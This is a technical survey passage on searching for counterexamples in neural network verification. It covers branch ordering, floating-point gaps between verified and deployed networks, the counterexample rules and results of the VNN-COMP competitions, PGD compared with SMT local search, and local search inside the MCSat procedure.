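Local search can also guide the branch-and-bound tree. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier that first opens the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. The paper's baseline instead opens them in the order it created them.

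For each subproblem, an approximate verifier computes p, a lower bound on how safely the specification holds. If p is positive, the subproblem is finished. If p is negative, the verifier also returns a possible counterexample, and Oliva runs the network on it. When this turns out to be a false alarm, Oliva scores the subproblem by

λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min,

where depth is the number of ReLUs already split, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p_min scales the bound. A more negative p gives a higher score, and so does greater depth, because the approximation is tighter after more splits. With λ = 0.5 and several thousand ReLUs, however, ten splits add less than 0.002 to the score, so the order depends almost entirely on p.

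The greedy version always takes the branch with the higher score. The other uses simulated annealing, which allows more random choices early in the run than later. At each fork it sometimes picks a branch at random, with a probability that depends on the difference between the scores and on a "temperature" that falls by 1% per round. Both versions can return unsat, because they change only the order of the subproblems and still finish every one before certifying the network.

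The evaluation covered 690 robustness problems on two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| Verifier | MNIST (178 problems) | CIFAR-10 (512 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, first come, first served | 161 | 115 |
| αβ-CROWN | 131 | 176 |
| NeuralSAT | 153 | 190 |
| Oliva, greedy | 162 | 377 |
| Oliva, annealing | 152 | 358 |

Oliva's largest speedups over the baseline were about 25 times on MNIST, with annealing, and about 80 times on CIFAR-10, with the greedy version. Median speedups were much smaller, at about 2.2 times over all the problems and between 1.0 and 1.2 times on the MNIST networks. In the worst case, Oliva took about 50 times as long as the baseline. The gains came mainly from problems with a counterexample. On problems that ended in a proof, Oliva took about as long as the baseline, as expected if every subproblem has to be finished anyway.

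The improvement came from the ordering by p, and the randomness contributed little. The greedy version solved 539 problems and the annealing version 510, and over five repeated runs their times were mostly within a factor of two of each other. The comparison with αβ-CROWN needs care because Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on an eight-core processor, while Wu and colleagues describe αβ-CROWN as a GPU-based tool.

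### What a step costs

All these methods use far more computation per step than the searches in the earlier sections:

| Method | What it searches | Computation in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Inputs | A forward and a backward pass |
| Sherlock | Inputs | A linear program, plus a mixed-integer program after each climb |
| Perakis and Tsiourvas | Linear regions | A linear program, and in the enhanced version small mixed-integer programs |
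| Relax-and-Walk | Linear regions | A linear program |
| DeepSoI | Phase patterns | A linear program over the relaxed network |
| Oliva | Subproblems | A bound computation for each of two new subproblems |

A forward pass through the digit classifier from the earlier sections takes 89,400 multiplications. The linear program for one region has 784 variables and 200 inequalities, one for each ReLU, plus the limits on the pixels. A textbook simplex step updates a table of about 200 × 984 numbers, which is about twice the work of a forward pass, and a solver may need hundreds of steps. By this rough estimate, one linear program takes as long as several hundred forward passes. Good solvers reduce this time, especially when they can continue from an earlier solution, as in DeepSoI.

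In measurements by Tong and colleagues on networks with 1,000 inputs and three layers of 500 neurons, Relax-and-Walk completed an average of three climbs in an hour on ten cores, and the enhanced sampling method completed one. A forward pass through such a network takes about a million multiplications, so a single core doing a billion multiplications per second could evaluate 3.6 million inputs in the same hour.

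In return, a linear program finds the exact best point in a whole linear region of inputs, whereas a gradient step only moves in a promising direction. But Tong and colleagues cite evidence that the gradient changes little between neighboring regions. If so, an attack that follows the gradient across region boundaries loses little accuracy and saves hundreds of forward passes per step. A later paper with almost the same title, *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025), turns to gradient-based algorithms for larger networks.

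The extra computation is easier to justify inside a complete verifier. A verifier that splits on ReLUs already solves a relaxation in every subproblem, and DeepSoI adds a few more linear programs with the same constraints. These programs can find counterexamples, but they also yield tighter bounds and a better choice of the next split, so they can shorten the proof even when no counterexample exists.

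## Does a counterexample hold in the deployed network?

The linear programs in the previous section look for inputs that violate a specification in real arithmetic. The program that runs the deployed network rounds its results, so it may give a slightly different output for the same input.

The real-valued network is the function that the weights and biases define when every operation is exact. The deployed network is the running program, including its number format, order of additions, software library and processor. The solver works on a formula that describes the network. A formula in linear real arithmetic can match a real-valued ReLU network, while a floating-point or bit-vector formula can match one particular implementation.

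*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses f(x) for the network's real-valued output and r(x, E) for the deployed network's output in environment E. Some environments add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. For these, r(x, E) is a set of possible outputs, and the deployed network meets a specification only if every output in the set is acceptable.

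### One sum, two labels

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Tsao and Talbot illustrate this with 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. Suppose these are the three products that an output neuron adds, and a classifier chooses label A if their sum is above 0.6 and label B otherwise.

| Calculation | Sum | Label |
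|---|---|---|
| Exact, with the decimals as written | 0.6 | B |
| Exact, with the stored 64-bit values | slightly above the stored 0.6 | A |
| 64-bit, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | A |
| 64-bit, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.6 | B |

The two exact rows differ because none of these decimals has an exact binary representation. A formula with the decimals and a formula with the stored values therefore describe different networks, even before any addition.

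The sums differ by about 10^−16, so the order matters only for inputs very close to the decision boundary. The difference can be much larger when a sum mixes large and small numbers. As an earlier section showed, adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 or 1 depending on the order. In 64-bit arithmetic, either order gives 1, so the number format matters too.

### Testing a counterexample

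Running the deployed network on a counterexample shows whether it holds there, but a proof about the real-valued network has no equivalent test. Extending the proof to the deployed network requires a separate bound on the rounding error. For example, if the proof shows that the correct label's score always exceeds every other score by at least 0.01, and rounding can change that lead by at most 0.001, the specification also holds in the deployed network. A proof that the lead is positive is not enough for this argument, because the lead could be smaller than the rounding error.

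One has to convert the solver's values into inputs that the program accepts before running the test. A solver for real arithmetic returns fractions, and solutions to linear programs tend to lie at the ends of the permitted intervals. Suppose a pixel may be at most 0.6 and the solver sets it to exactly 0.6. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.60000002, which is outside the interval. Rounding down gives about 0.59999996, which is allowed, but the output may then satisfy the specification.

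A counterexample can also fail without any rounding of the input. For the small network and the claim "y is at most 1.5", one such counterexample is x1 = 0.5 + 2^−24 (about 0.50000006) and x2 = 1. Both inputs are 32-bit numbers. In real arithmetic, y is 1.5 + 2^−24, so the claim is false. In 32-bit arithmetic, x1 + x2 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down to 1.5, so the claim holds.

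Requiring a larger violation, such as y ≥ 1.6, avoids most of these failures but misses counterexamples with a smaller violation. Another option is to run the deployed network throughout the search, so that every input the search reports has already passed the test. StageSAT's exact check is similar, but it uses the arithmetic of the machine that runs the solver.

Szász and colleagues call a search on the deployed implementation "practically complete". They call a method "complete" if it accepts every true claim. A search that reports "true" whenever it finds no counterexample meets this definition, but it isn't sound, because it also accepts false claims when it misses their counterexamples.

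### Counterexamples that real arithmetic leaves out

Rounding can also create a violation. For example, suppose the claim about the small network is that if x2 is at most 0.0000001, then y is at most 0.0000002. This is true in real arithmetic, because y is at most 2·x2 when x2 is positive and at most 0 otherwise. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.00000009, the exact value of y is 0.00000018.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum x1 + x2 rounds up to about 1.00000012 and the difference x1 − x2 rounds down to about 0.99999988. These two results differ by about 0.00000024, which violates the claim. No search over the real-valued formula can return this input, because the input does not satisfy the formula. A complete solver would correctly return unsat for that formula, even though the deployed network violates the claim on this input.

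Rounding also explains why the 32-bit SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), can decrease as x increases, as in the example in the first section. When x rises from 15 to about 15.0000029, the denominator should rise from 16 to about 16.0000029. But representable numbers are further apart above 16 than below it, so the denominator rounds to about 16.0000038. It has then grown proportionally more than the numerator, so the quotient falls.

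These violations are tiny, and a specification with a small tolerance would allow them. They matter more when the program compares two nearly equal scores, or when someone searches for inputs at the boundary.

### The same network in eight environments

Running a counterexample once tests it in only one environment. To show how much the environment can matter, Szász and colleagues added neurons to a digit classifier. The output of these neurons depends on the order of additions or on the number format, and they change the classifier's predictions in some environments but not in others.

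For one of these networks, they measured accuracy on ordinary test images with two libraries, PyTorch and Flux. They ran each library on a CPU and a GPU, with images either one at a time or in batches of ten.

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

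With the same weights and images, changing only the batch size in PyTorch on a GPU changes the classifier from almost always wrong to almost always right. A counterexample tested one image at a time could therefore give a different result on a server that processes images in batches.

The researchers then used eight verifiers, in ten configurations, to check whether four such networks were robust on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the behaviour of the network in the table. None detected the change that depends on the number format, or another that only a few orders of addition trigger. That last change did not appear in any of the eight environments, so missing it is a failure only if a proof must cover every possible order.

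Several of these verifiers already allow for rounding by computing an interval for each result and rounding its ends outwards. This works if the verifier and the program add in the same order. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 16,777,216 and 1 gives the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains every result the program could compute. But if the verifier subtracts before adding the 1, it gets exactly 1 and rules out 0, which the program may well return.

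A verifier could try to cover all orders of addition, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. They expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order. They also deliberately constructed the networks they tested, so their experiments show that a verified network can behave very differently once deployed, but don't measure how often ordinary trained networks do.

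Integer arithmetic removes much of the difficulty. If the accumulator is wide enough, integer sums are exact, so their order doesn't matter. Order also doesn't matter if the sums wrap around, but it does if the hardware saturates after each addition. In saturating signed 8-bit arithmetic, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 100 if the program subtracts first, but 27 if it adds first, because 200 becomes 127.

### Verified networks that fail

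An attacker doesn't need to alter the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked fixed networks whose robustness claims came from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained the networks on handwritten digits and small color photographs to resist attacks. They then tested five of PyTorch's implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The five implementations all represent the same real-valued function but usually have different rounding errors.

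Jia and Rinard's attack starts from an ordinary image and adjusts its brightness until MIPVerify only just certifies it as robust. For some image in the permitted neighbourhood, the correct label then scores only slightly higher than another label. They find such an image and make tiny random changes to it, looking for a version that the deployed network misclassifies. For each implementation, they find misclassified images that MIPVerify had ruled out.

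The random changes work because rounding errors vary erratically from one input to the next. In one test, Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by at most 0.000001, and the output fluctuated by much more than that. Every ReLU stayed in the same phase, so the fluctuations came from accumulated rounding error. A random search in the deployed arithmetic is a natural way to exploit these fluctuations. But the search starts next to the boundary, and it would be unlikely to succeed from a certified image with a comfortable margin.

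According to Szász and colleagues, the attack that Zombori and colleagues published in 2021 exploits numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver rather than the gap between the real-valued and deployed networks. The verifier can then certify a network that contains a hidden change in behaviour. When Szász and colleagues tried this attack, it misled MIPVerify and two other verifiers that rely on optimization, but verifiers that only propagate bounds through the layers detected the hidden behaviour.

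Solver errors also occur without an attacker. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which the verifier Marabou passed queries to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed for queries expected to have counterexamples. The team behind a competing verifier, αβ-CROWN, helped discover the problem.

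Tsao and Talbot propose a solver called JET that avoids wrong proofs by rounding every interval outwards, on both CPUs and GPUs. JET divides the permitted inputs into boxes and discards a box when the intervals show that it contains no counterexample. Otherwise, it runs the network on the midpoint of the box and returns "sat" if the output violates the specification, or splits the box in two if it doesn't. It returns "unsat" only after discarding every box, and "unknown" if some boxes become narrower than 0.000001 and remain unresolved.

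Tsao and Talbot's workshop paper compares JET with four other verifiers on nine queries from a competition benchmark, with a five-minute limit. Many verifiers run a quick attack before attempting a proof, but Tsao and Talbot turned this step off. On two small queries that have counterexamples, the CPU version of αβ-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT both wrongly returned unsat. PyRAT controls its rounding only on a CPU, where it timed out on both queries.

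JET found counterexamples for the same two queries and gave no wrong answers, but it timed out on the other seven. NeuralSAT solved eight of the nine. The test is very small, but it shows one benefit of running a counterexample search alongside a proof method. A valid counterexample prevents a false proof, whatever arithmetic the proof method uses. αβ-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it ran with attacks switched on.

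### Software verifiers on neural network code

One way to narrow the gap is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, to test verifiers on this task. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each contains a specification, and the researchers established in advance that 450 programs are safe and 462 are unsafe because they have a counterexample. They classified many of the smallest programs by trying every 32-bit input.

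They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%. The rest ended without a verdict. The unsafe programs are the relevant ones for counterexample search:

| Verifier | Correctly called unsafe, of 462 | Wrongly called safe | False alarms on the 450 safe programs |
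|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 305 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 71 | 0 | 82 |
| UAutomizer | 27 | 0 | 12 |
| PeSCo | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2LS | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Taken together, the verifiers were right on about 15% of the unsafe programs and 7% of the safe ones. Almost all of this difference comes from CBMC, and more than a quarter of its unsafe verdicts were false alarms. Without CBMC, the figures are 7% and 6%.

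Many of CBMC's false alarms arose because it let functions such as the exponential return almost any number. When Manino and colleagues added C code for these functions, the false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while the correct unsafe verdicts fell only from 305 to 279. Some false alarms occurred in programs without such functions.

Running the program on the reported counterexample exposes these errors. CBMC reports the input behind each unsafe verdict. When the researchers reran spurious counterexamples from ReLU networks, the outputs met the specification. Pinaka doesn't report the input, so nobody can check its unsafe verdicts this way. The table counts verdicts, not confirmed counterexamples, and Manino and colleagues warn that some correct verdicts may be lucky guesses.

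Almost every verifier failed on the larger networks. CBMC gave correct verdicts on 80 of the 296 programs that contain networks trained for control tasks, such as docking a spacecraft, and the other seven verifiers solved none. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 programs in a family of small networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change. All the programs it solved above the smallest layer width were unsafe.

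These results are for versions from the 2024 software verification competition. Manino and colleagues, who help develop ESBMC, also tested later versions of it. The 2025 version found 97 of the unsafe programs but wrongly reported ten others as safe, and the 2026 version found 55 and made no errors.

For the benchmark, Manino and colleagues translated 208 unsafe queries from VNN-COMP, the main competition for neural network verifiers, into C and reran the known counterexamples from real-valued verifiers. For two queries, none of the counterexamples violated the specification in the C program. The other 206 remained in the benchmark as unsafe. Most violations in this sample were evidently large enough to persist despite the change of arithmetic, unlike the ones that Jia and Rinard constructed at the boundary.

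### How the competition accepts a counterexample

The organizers of VNN-COMP have to decide whether a counterexample is valid, usually without knowing the right answer to the query in advance. When verifiers disagreed in 2025, the burden of proof was on the one that reported a violation, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organizers ignored any output the verifier had supplied and recomputed the output from the input with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

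Past competitions also allowed small violations of the constraints, which can make a true claim appear false. In the small network, for example, y is at most 2. But if each input may exceed its limit by 0.0001, then x1 = x2 = 1.0001 gives y = 2.0002, an apparent counterexample. A competition with this rule could accept both a correct proof of the claim and this counterexample.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a stricter rule:

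1. The input must satisfy the precondition exactly, with no tolerance.
2. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, on the CPU of the machine that the verifier's team chose for the competition.
3. If the recomputed output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns 10 points and proves any unsat answer to the same query wrong, which costs the other verifier 150 points.
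4. If the output satisfies the constraints for a violation only with an absolute tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but the organizers can't use it to penalize an unsat answer.

The tolerance protects a verifier that finds a violation in real arithmetic that disappears when ONNX Runtime rounds. It also lets verifiers earn points for some inputs that violate nothing. At (1, 1), the small network outputs exactly 2, so a verifier that submitted this input as a counterexample to "y is at most 2" would earn 10 points, the same as a verifier that proved the claim. This is acceptable in a competition, but someone who needs to know whether a network is safe should treat such an input as unconfirmed.

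Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is a floating-point computation, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may violate the specification on one system but not on another. Fixing the software version makes the competition's decision reproducible, but it doesn't determine what another device will compute. The equivalent check for a particular product is to run the input on the product's own software and processor, with the batch sizes it uses in service. If the order of additions can vary between runs, a single violation refutes the specification, but an input that satisfies it in one run may still violate it in another.

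## How does it compare with other methods, and what does a failed search show?

Someone who wants a counterexample for a trained network usually tries a gradient attack first. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Like SMT local search, it holds one complete input, changes it step by step, and can answer only sat. For a robustness claim, it works like this:

1. Choose a random input that meets the precondition.
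2. Run the network and compute the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. If the margin is positive, stop and report the input.
3. Work backwards through the layers to get the slope of the margin with respect to every pixel.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the margin.
5. If a pixel has left its permitted interval, move it back to the nearest end. This is the projection. Return to step 2.
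6. After a set number of steps, start again from a new random input.

For the claim "y is at most 1.5" on the small network, the margin is y − 1.5. At (0.3, 0.4) only the first ReLU is active, so y is x1 + x2 = 0.7 and rises equally fast with both inputs. A step of 0.4 in each input leads to (0.7, 0.8), where y is exactly 1.5 and the claim still holds. The next step leads to (1.1, 1.2), which the projection moves back to (1, 1). There y is 2, and the search stops.

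### Four differences from SMT local search

PGD follows a slope, which gives a direction for all the inputs at once, but the user has to choose the step size. A critical move gives an exact distance, but for only one variable. On a plateau, PGD has no direction to follow, while large moves can sometimes cross it.

PGD also needs a network with informative gradients. A quantized network rounds its intermediate results, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero except at the jumps. An attacker can use the gradient of a smooth substitute in the backward pass, but that gradient may point the wrong way. Local search over bit-vectors runs the integer arithmetic directly, without a substitute.

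Third, PGD and SMT local search handle logic differently. PGD maximizes a single number, so an "or" of several violations becomes a maximum and an "and" becomes a minimum. For example, to show that "do nothing" can have the lowest of the five ACAS Xu scores, the attack subtracts its score from each of the other four and tries to increase the smallest difference. The gradient of this minimum depends only on the smallest difference, so a step may reduce the other three. An "or" in the precondition usually requires a separate attack for each part. If the precondition relates inputs to each other, as in x1 ≤ x2, the projection becomes a small optimization problem. SMT local search accepts all of these constraints in one formula.

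Most network specifications don't need this flexibility. According to Ladner and colleagues, specifications in the 2026 competition were "or"s of "and"s, which PGD can handle with maxima and minima. However, the competition's new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, also allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property.

Finally, a PGD step takes little computation. On the digit classifier from the earlier sections, a step takes about 180,000 multiplications for its forward and backward passes and changes all 784 pixels. A search that tries both ends of every pixel's interval must evaluate 1,568 candidates, which takes 17.4 million multiplications even if it recomputes only what each pixel affects. That is about 100 times the work of a PGD step, and it changes only one pixel.

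### Counterexamples in the 2026 competition

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Adding up the best tool's count on each benchmark gives 1,183 accepted counterexamples, so tools found one for at least 35% of the instances, though a few may violate the specification only within the competition's tolerance. More than half of the counterexamples came from one benchmark, safeNLP, which has 1,080 queries about small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs.

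αβ-CROWN won, as it had in 2024 and 2025, and found 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool in two months, came second with 1,161.

Several tools search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of samples, and Brix and colleagues report that its 2024 version also searches first. Kaulen entered SuperSimple as a deliberately simple baseline. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the property by computing bounds, and gives up if both fail. Agate instead ran an attack and a proof method in parallel.

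SobolBox tests evenly spread sample points, then starts general-purpose optimizers from the most promising ones. It is probably the entrant closest to SMT local search, because it treats the network as a black box, without using its internals to compute gradients.

The tools competed on different sets of benchmarks, so their totals aren't directly comparable. The table below compares each tool's count with αβ-CROWN's, using only the benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues list a result for that tool.

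| Tool | Search method | Counterexamples found, against αβ-CROWN | Without safeNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| n2v | PGD | 1,045 against 1,134 | 401 against 472 |
| SuperSimple | PGD | 1,007 against 1,087 | 345 against 425 |
| NNV | Samples | 963 against 1,101 | 318 against 439 |
| SobolBox | Samples and black-box optimizers | 355 against 827 | 152 against 165 |

NNV and n2v may have found some of their counterexamples during the proof stage. SobolBox did well on all its benchmarks except safeNLP, but its developer entered it in only 11, and five of those have networks with six inputs or fewer. The 20-second limit on safeNLP may also have hurt its results, since SobolBox often took more than a minute on ACAS Xu queries that had no counterexample.

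Successful searches were usually quick. On ACAS Xu, αβ-CROWN found all 47 counterexamples, each in about half a second or less. SobolBox found 42, each in under half a second, and SuperSimple found 38, each in between 0.2 and about 6 seconds. On a benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, SuperSimple typically needed about 0.2 seconds. These times exclude program startup, and of the three tools, only αβ-CROWN had a GPU.

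The tools differ more clearly on harder cases. αβ-CROWN found one ACAS Xu counterexample in 0.36 seconds and a verifier called Bright found it in 48.9 seconds, but neither SuperSimple nor SobolBox found it.

Agate's result shows why counterexamples should be checked before they are reported. A late bug in the code that wrote out Agate's counterexamples made them invalid. The organizers counted 955 of its answers as incorrect, and it finished last with a score of 0.

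### General SMT solvers and the missing comparison

General SMT solvers have performed poorly on neural networks. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of the ACAS Xu queries in the 2017 test by Katz and colleagues, although that is weak evidence about current versions.

None of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition is a general SMT solver. General solvers can read the first version of VNN-LIB, which was a subset of SMT-LIB, so the file format isn't the main obstacle, although someone would still have to translate the network. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, uses the architecture of an SMT solver but replaces the arithmetic part with methods designed for networks. SobolBox uses Z3 only to read the input bounds and to compare the output bounds with the specification.

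Marabou, the verifier that uses DeepSoI, came third in the 2024 competition, but it is not on Kaulen and colleagues' list of 2025 entrants or among the 2026 entrants. The competition therefore has no recent result for local search over ReLU phases either.

The experiments in the earlier sections mostly tested LocalSMT(RA), FourierSMT, Bitwuzla and StageSAT on formulas from other fields, so these solvers can't be ranked against PGD. A direct comparison would give every program the same networks, processor and time limit, and would use instances with known counterexamples. It would use PGD as the baseline and check every reported counterexample by running the network on it.

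ACAS Xu would be a good first benchmark for a comparison because its networks are small. Each local search solver should run with several random seeds on two versions of every query, one with separate variables for the neurons and one with only the inputs free, because the search behaves so differently on them. Since PGD solves most of these instances in seconds, the informative ones are the nine that SuperSimple missed.

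Two other benchmarks would test the supposed strengths of SMT local search. The first has 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers with binarized convolutions, where slopes help little. αβ-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found 1. No other tool has a listed result. A local search over bits or bit-vectors might do well on these networks, but their inputs are images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels, so each step would have thousands of possible moves.

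For the second, SAT ReLU, Manino generated 100 random true/false formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. The first output reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfied, and the second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. SuperSimple got credit for 34 of the 50 counterexamples, SobolBox for 49 and n2v for all 50.

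SobolBox has a separate mode for problems with binary inputs and outputs, which it may have used here. This mode rounds samples to 0 or 1, then runs a stochastic local search that repeatedly mutates the current assignment and keeps improvements. WalkSAT could search the original formulas directly, and 100 variables is a small problem for it. Comparing WalkSAT's running time on a formula with that of a numeric local search on the corresponding network would show how much the encoding slows the search.

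A comparison limited to instances with known counterexamples favors the tools that found them, so a fair comparison should also include some unsolved instances. If SMT local search found a valid counterexample for one of those, it would have solved an instance that no competition entrant could.

### What random samples can show

For uniform random sampling, one can calculate the chance of missing a counterexample. In the small network, 3/128 of the square, or about 2.3%, violates "y is at most 1.5". One random input misses this patch with probability 125/128, so 100 independent inputs all miss it with probability

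(125/128)^100 ≈ 0.09.

With 195 inputs, the probability falls below 1%.

The calculation requires knowing the violating fraction in advance, and it is normally unknown. If n uniform samples all satisfy the specification, they show only that the fraction is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 such samples the limit is about 3%, which is still larger than the actual patch.

For an image, the fraction of inputs that are counterexamples can be far too small for sampling to detect, even when a counterexample is easy to find. Suppose that all 784 pixels affect the gap between two scores equally and linearly, and that the label changes once the gap has shrunk by half the largest possible amount. The slope is then the same everywhere, so PGD reaches a counterexample almost at once by moving every pixel in the direction that shrinks the gap.

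Random changes mostly cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, the chance that a uniform sample changes the label is less than 1 in 10^42. If a billion samples left the label unchanged, we could correctly conclude that counterexamples are rare. But the robustness claim is that none exist, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

### What a failed guided search can show

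A guided search doesn't draw independent samples. A million steps may cover only a small area or keep returning to the same local maximum, so one can't put the number of steps into the formula above.

Restarts can be independent, in which case k random starts all fail with probability (1 − q)^k, where q is the probability that one start leads to a counterexample. Gradient ascent succeeds from half of the small network's square, so a search with ten random starts fails about once in 1,000 runs. But q depends on the search method as well as the network and, like the violating fraction, is unknown before the search.

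Even a search that climbs well can have a small q. For example, a network with one input between 0 and 1 might have an output with a spike 0.001 wide, and slope upwards away from the spike on both sides. Gradient ascent with small steps reaches the top of the spike only if it starts on the spike, so q is 0.001, and the probability that a thousand starts all fail is 37%. Even a very large number of failed starts would show only that this method rarely finds a counterexample.

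The competition results give a rough idea of how often a counterexample exists when a PGD search fails to find one. For several benchmarks, the table compares the number of counterexamples SuperSimple found with the highest number any tool found.

| Benchmark | Instances | Found by SuperSimple | Found by the best tool | Missed, out of those where SuperSimple found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 0 of 418 |
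| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 0 of 167 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 39 | 4 of 165 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 38 | 47 | 9 of 148 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 0 | 6 | 6 of 69 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 34 | 50 | 16 of 66 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 0 | 45 | 45 of 60 |

On safeNLP, every instance without a PGD counterexample turned out to be safe. On SoundnessBench, at least three quarters were unsafe. The same search, with the same result, therefore means very different things on different benchmarks. (The organizers rejected another 14 of SuperSimple's answers on SAT ReLU, so some of its 16 misses there may be invalid counterexamples rather than failed searches.)

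SoundnessBench was designed to produce this result. It includes counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding, in order to catch verifiers that "prove" false claims, so we can learn little from it about ordinary networks. The six on ml4acopf are more worrying. This benchmark checks networks that predict how to run a power grid, and its perturbation sizes and thresholds were set so that a simple PGD attack found no counterexamples. SobolBox found three without using the network's slopes.

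A failed search is better evidence that a property holds when the attack is stronger. One benchmark of small vision transformers excludes every image for which PGD found a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. No tool found a counterexample for any of the remaining 200 instances, and αβ-CROWN proved 123 of them safe.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, and nobody has a counterexample to any of them. The benchmark's designers warn that such filtering makes false proofs hard to detect, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample.

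SobolBox sometimes answers unsat based on its search. It estimates the range of each output from the extremes it has found, and answers unsat if no values in those ranges would violate the specification. The true ranges may be wider, so its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". StageSAT makes a similar judgment but reports it more cautiously as "unsat-guess".

The organizers accepted 204 of SobolBox's unsat answers, all but one for networks with at most five inputs. They marked two other answers incorrect, both on a benchmark of image generators. SobolBox found ten of the twelve known counterexamples on that benchmark, so the two errors were most likely unsat answers for the two counterexamples it missed.

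An error rate of about 1% is low enough for a competition, where guessing unsat gains points on average as long as fewer than one guess in 16 is wrong, but it may be far too high for an aircraft. The same rate also can't be assumed for networks with hundreds of inputs, because SobolBox has only one accepted unsat answer for them.

### Local search inside a solver that can prove unsat

A failed search can still help a solver that has another way to reach a proof. Bitwuzla can run local search first and then switch to bit-blasting, and DeepSoI's failed runs help its verifier choose the next split. Lipparini, Hader and colleagues combine local search more closely with MCSat in the SMT solver Yices2 (*Boosting MCSat Modulo Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic via Local Search*, 2025).

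Yices2 can use MCSat (model constructing satisfiability), which builds up an assignment one decision at a time, choosing truth values for constraints and numbers for variables. It records its decisions and their consequences in a list called the trail. For each variable, it also keeps a feasible set, the values still consistent with the trail. If it reaches a contradiction, it learns a new constraint that explains the conflict, undoes some decisions and continues. It returns sat when it has assigned everything, and unsat when it finds a contradiction with no decisions left to undo.

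MCSat normally chooses a number that is feasible and easy to compute with, or reuses the variable's previous value. Neither rule considers whether the number is likely to lead to a full solution. In the new version, local search suggests the numbers:

1. After 50 conflicts, MCSat pauses and starts a local search. It waits for more conflicts before each later call.
2. The search treats numbers already on the trail as fixed. Other variables start from their previous values if these are still feasible, and otherwise from some other feasible value.
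3. The program simplifies the formula using the truth values on the trail, so the search doesn't spend time on constraints that MCSat has already ruled out.
4. The search lowers a cost that adds the violations across an "and" and multiplies them across an "or", as goSAT does. A false s < t costs |s − t| + 1.
5. MCSat stores the resulting numbers and tries them first in later decisions, as long as they are feasible. It also gives priority to the variables that did most to lower the cost.

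In one of the paper's examples, the formula has three integer variables, and the trail already contains x = 1, xy = 1 and z² > 1. So y must be 1, and z can be any integer except −1, 0 and 1. The remaining constraint, x + 2yz > 0, becomes 1 + 2z > 0.

Suppose the last value of z was −2. The left side is then −3, so the cost is 3 + 1 = 4. Raising z by 1 at a time gives costs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, reaching 0 at z = 2. The search can pass through the three values that violate z² > 1 because the cost still falls at every step. Lipparini and colleagues also add a move that jumps directly from one part of a feasible set to another, here from the negative to the positive values. MCSat then tries z = 2 and returns sat.

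Without the suggestion, MCSat might have tried z = −2 again, found a conflict and learned from it. A poor suggestion therefore slows the search but can't make the answer wrong, because MCSat checks every value against the constraints and local search never decides that the formula is unsatisfiable.

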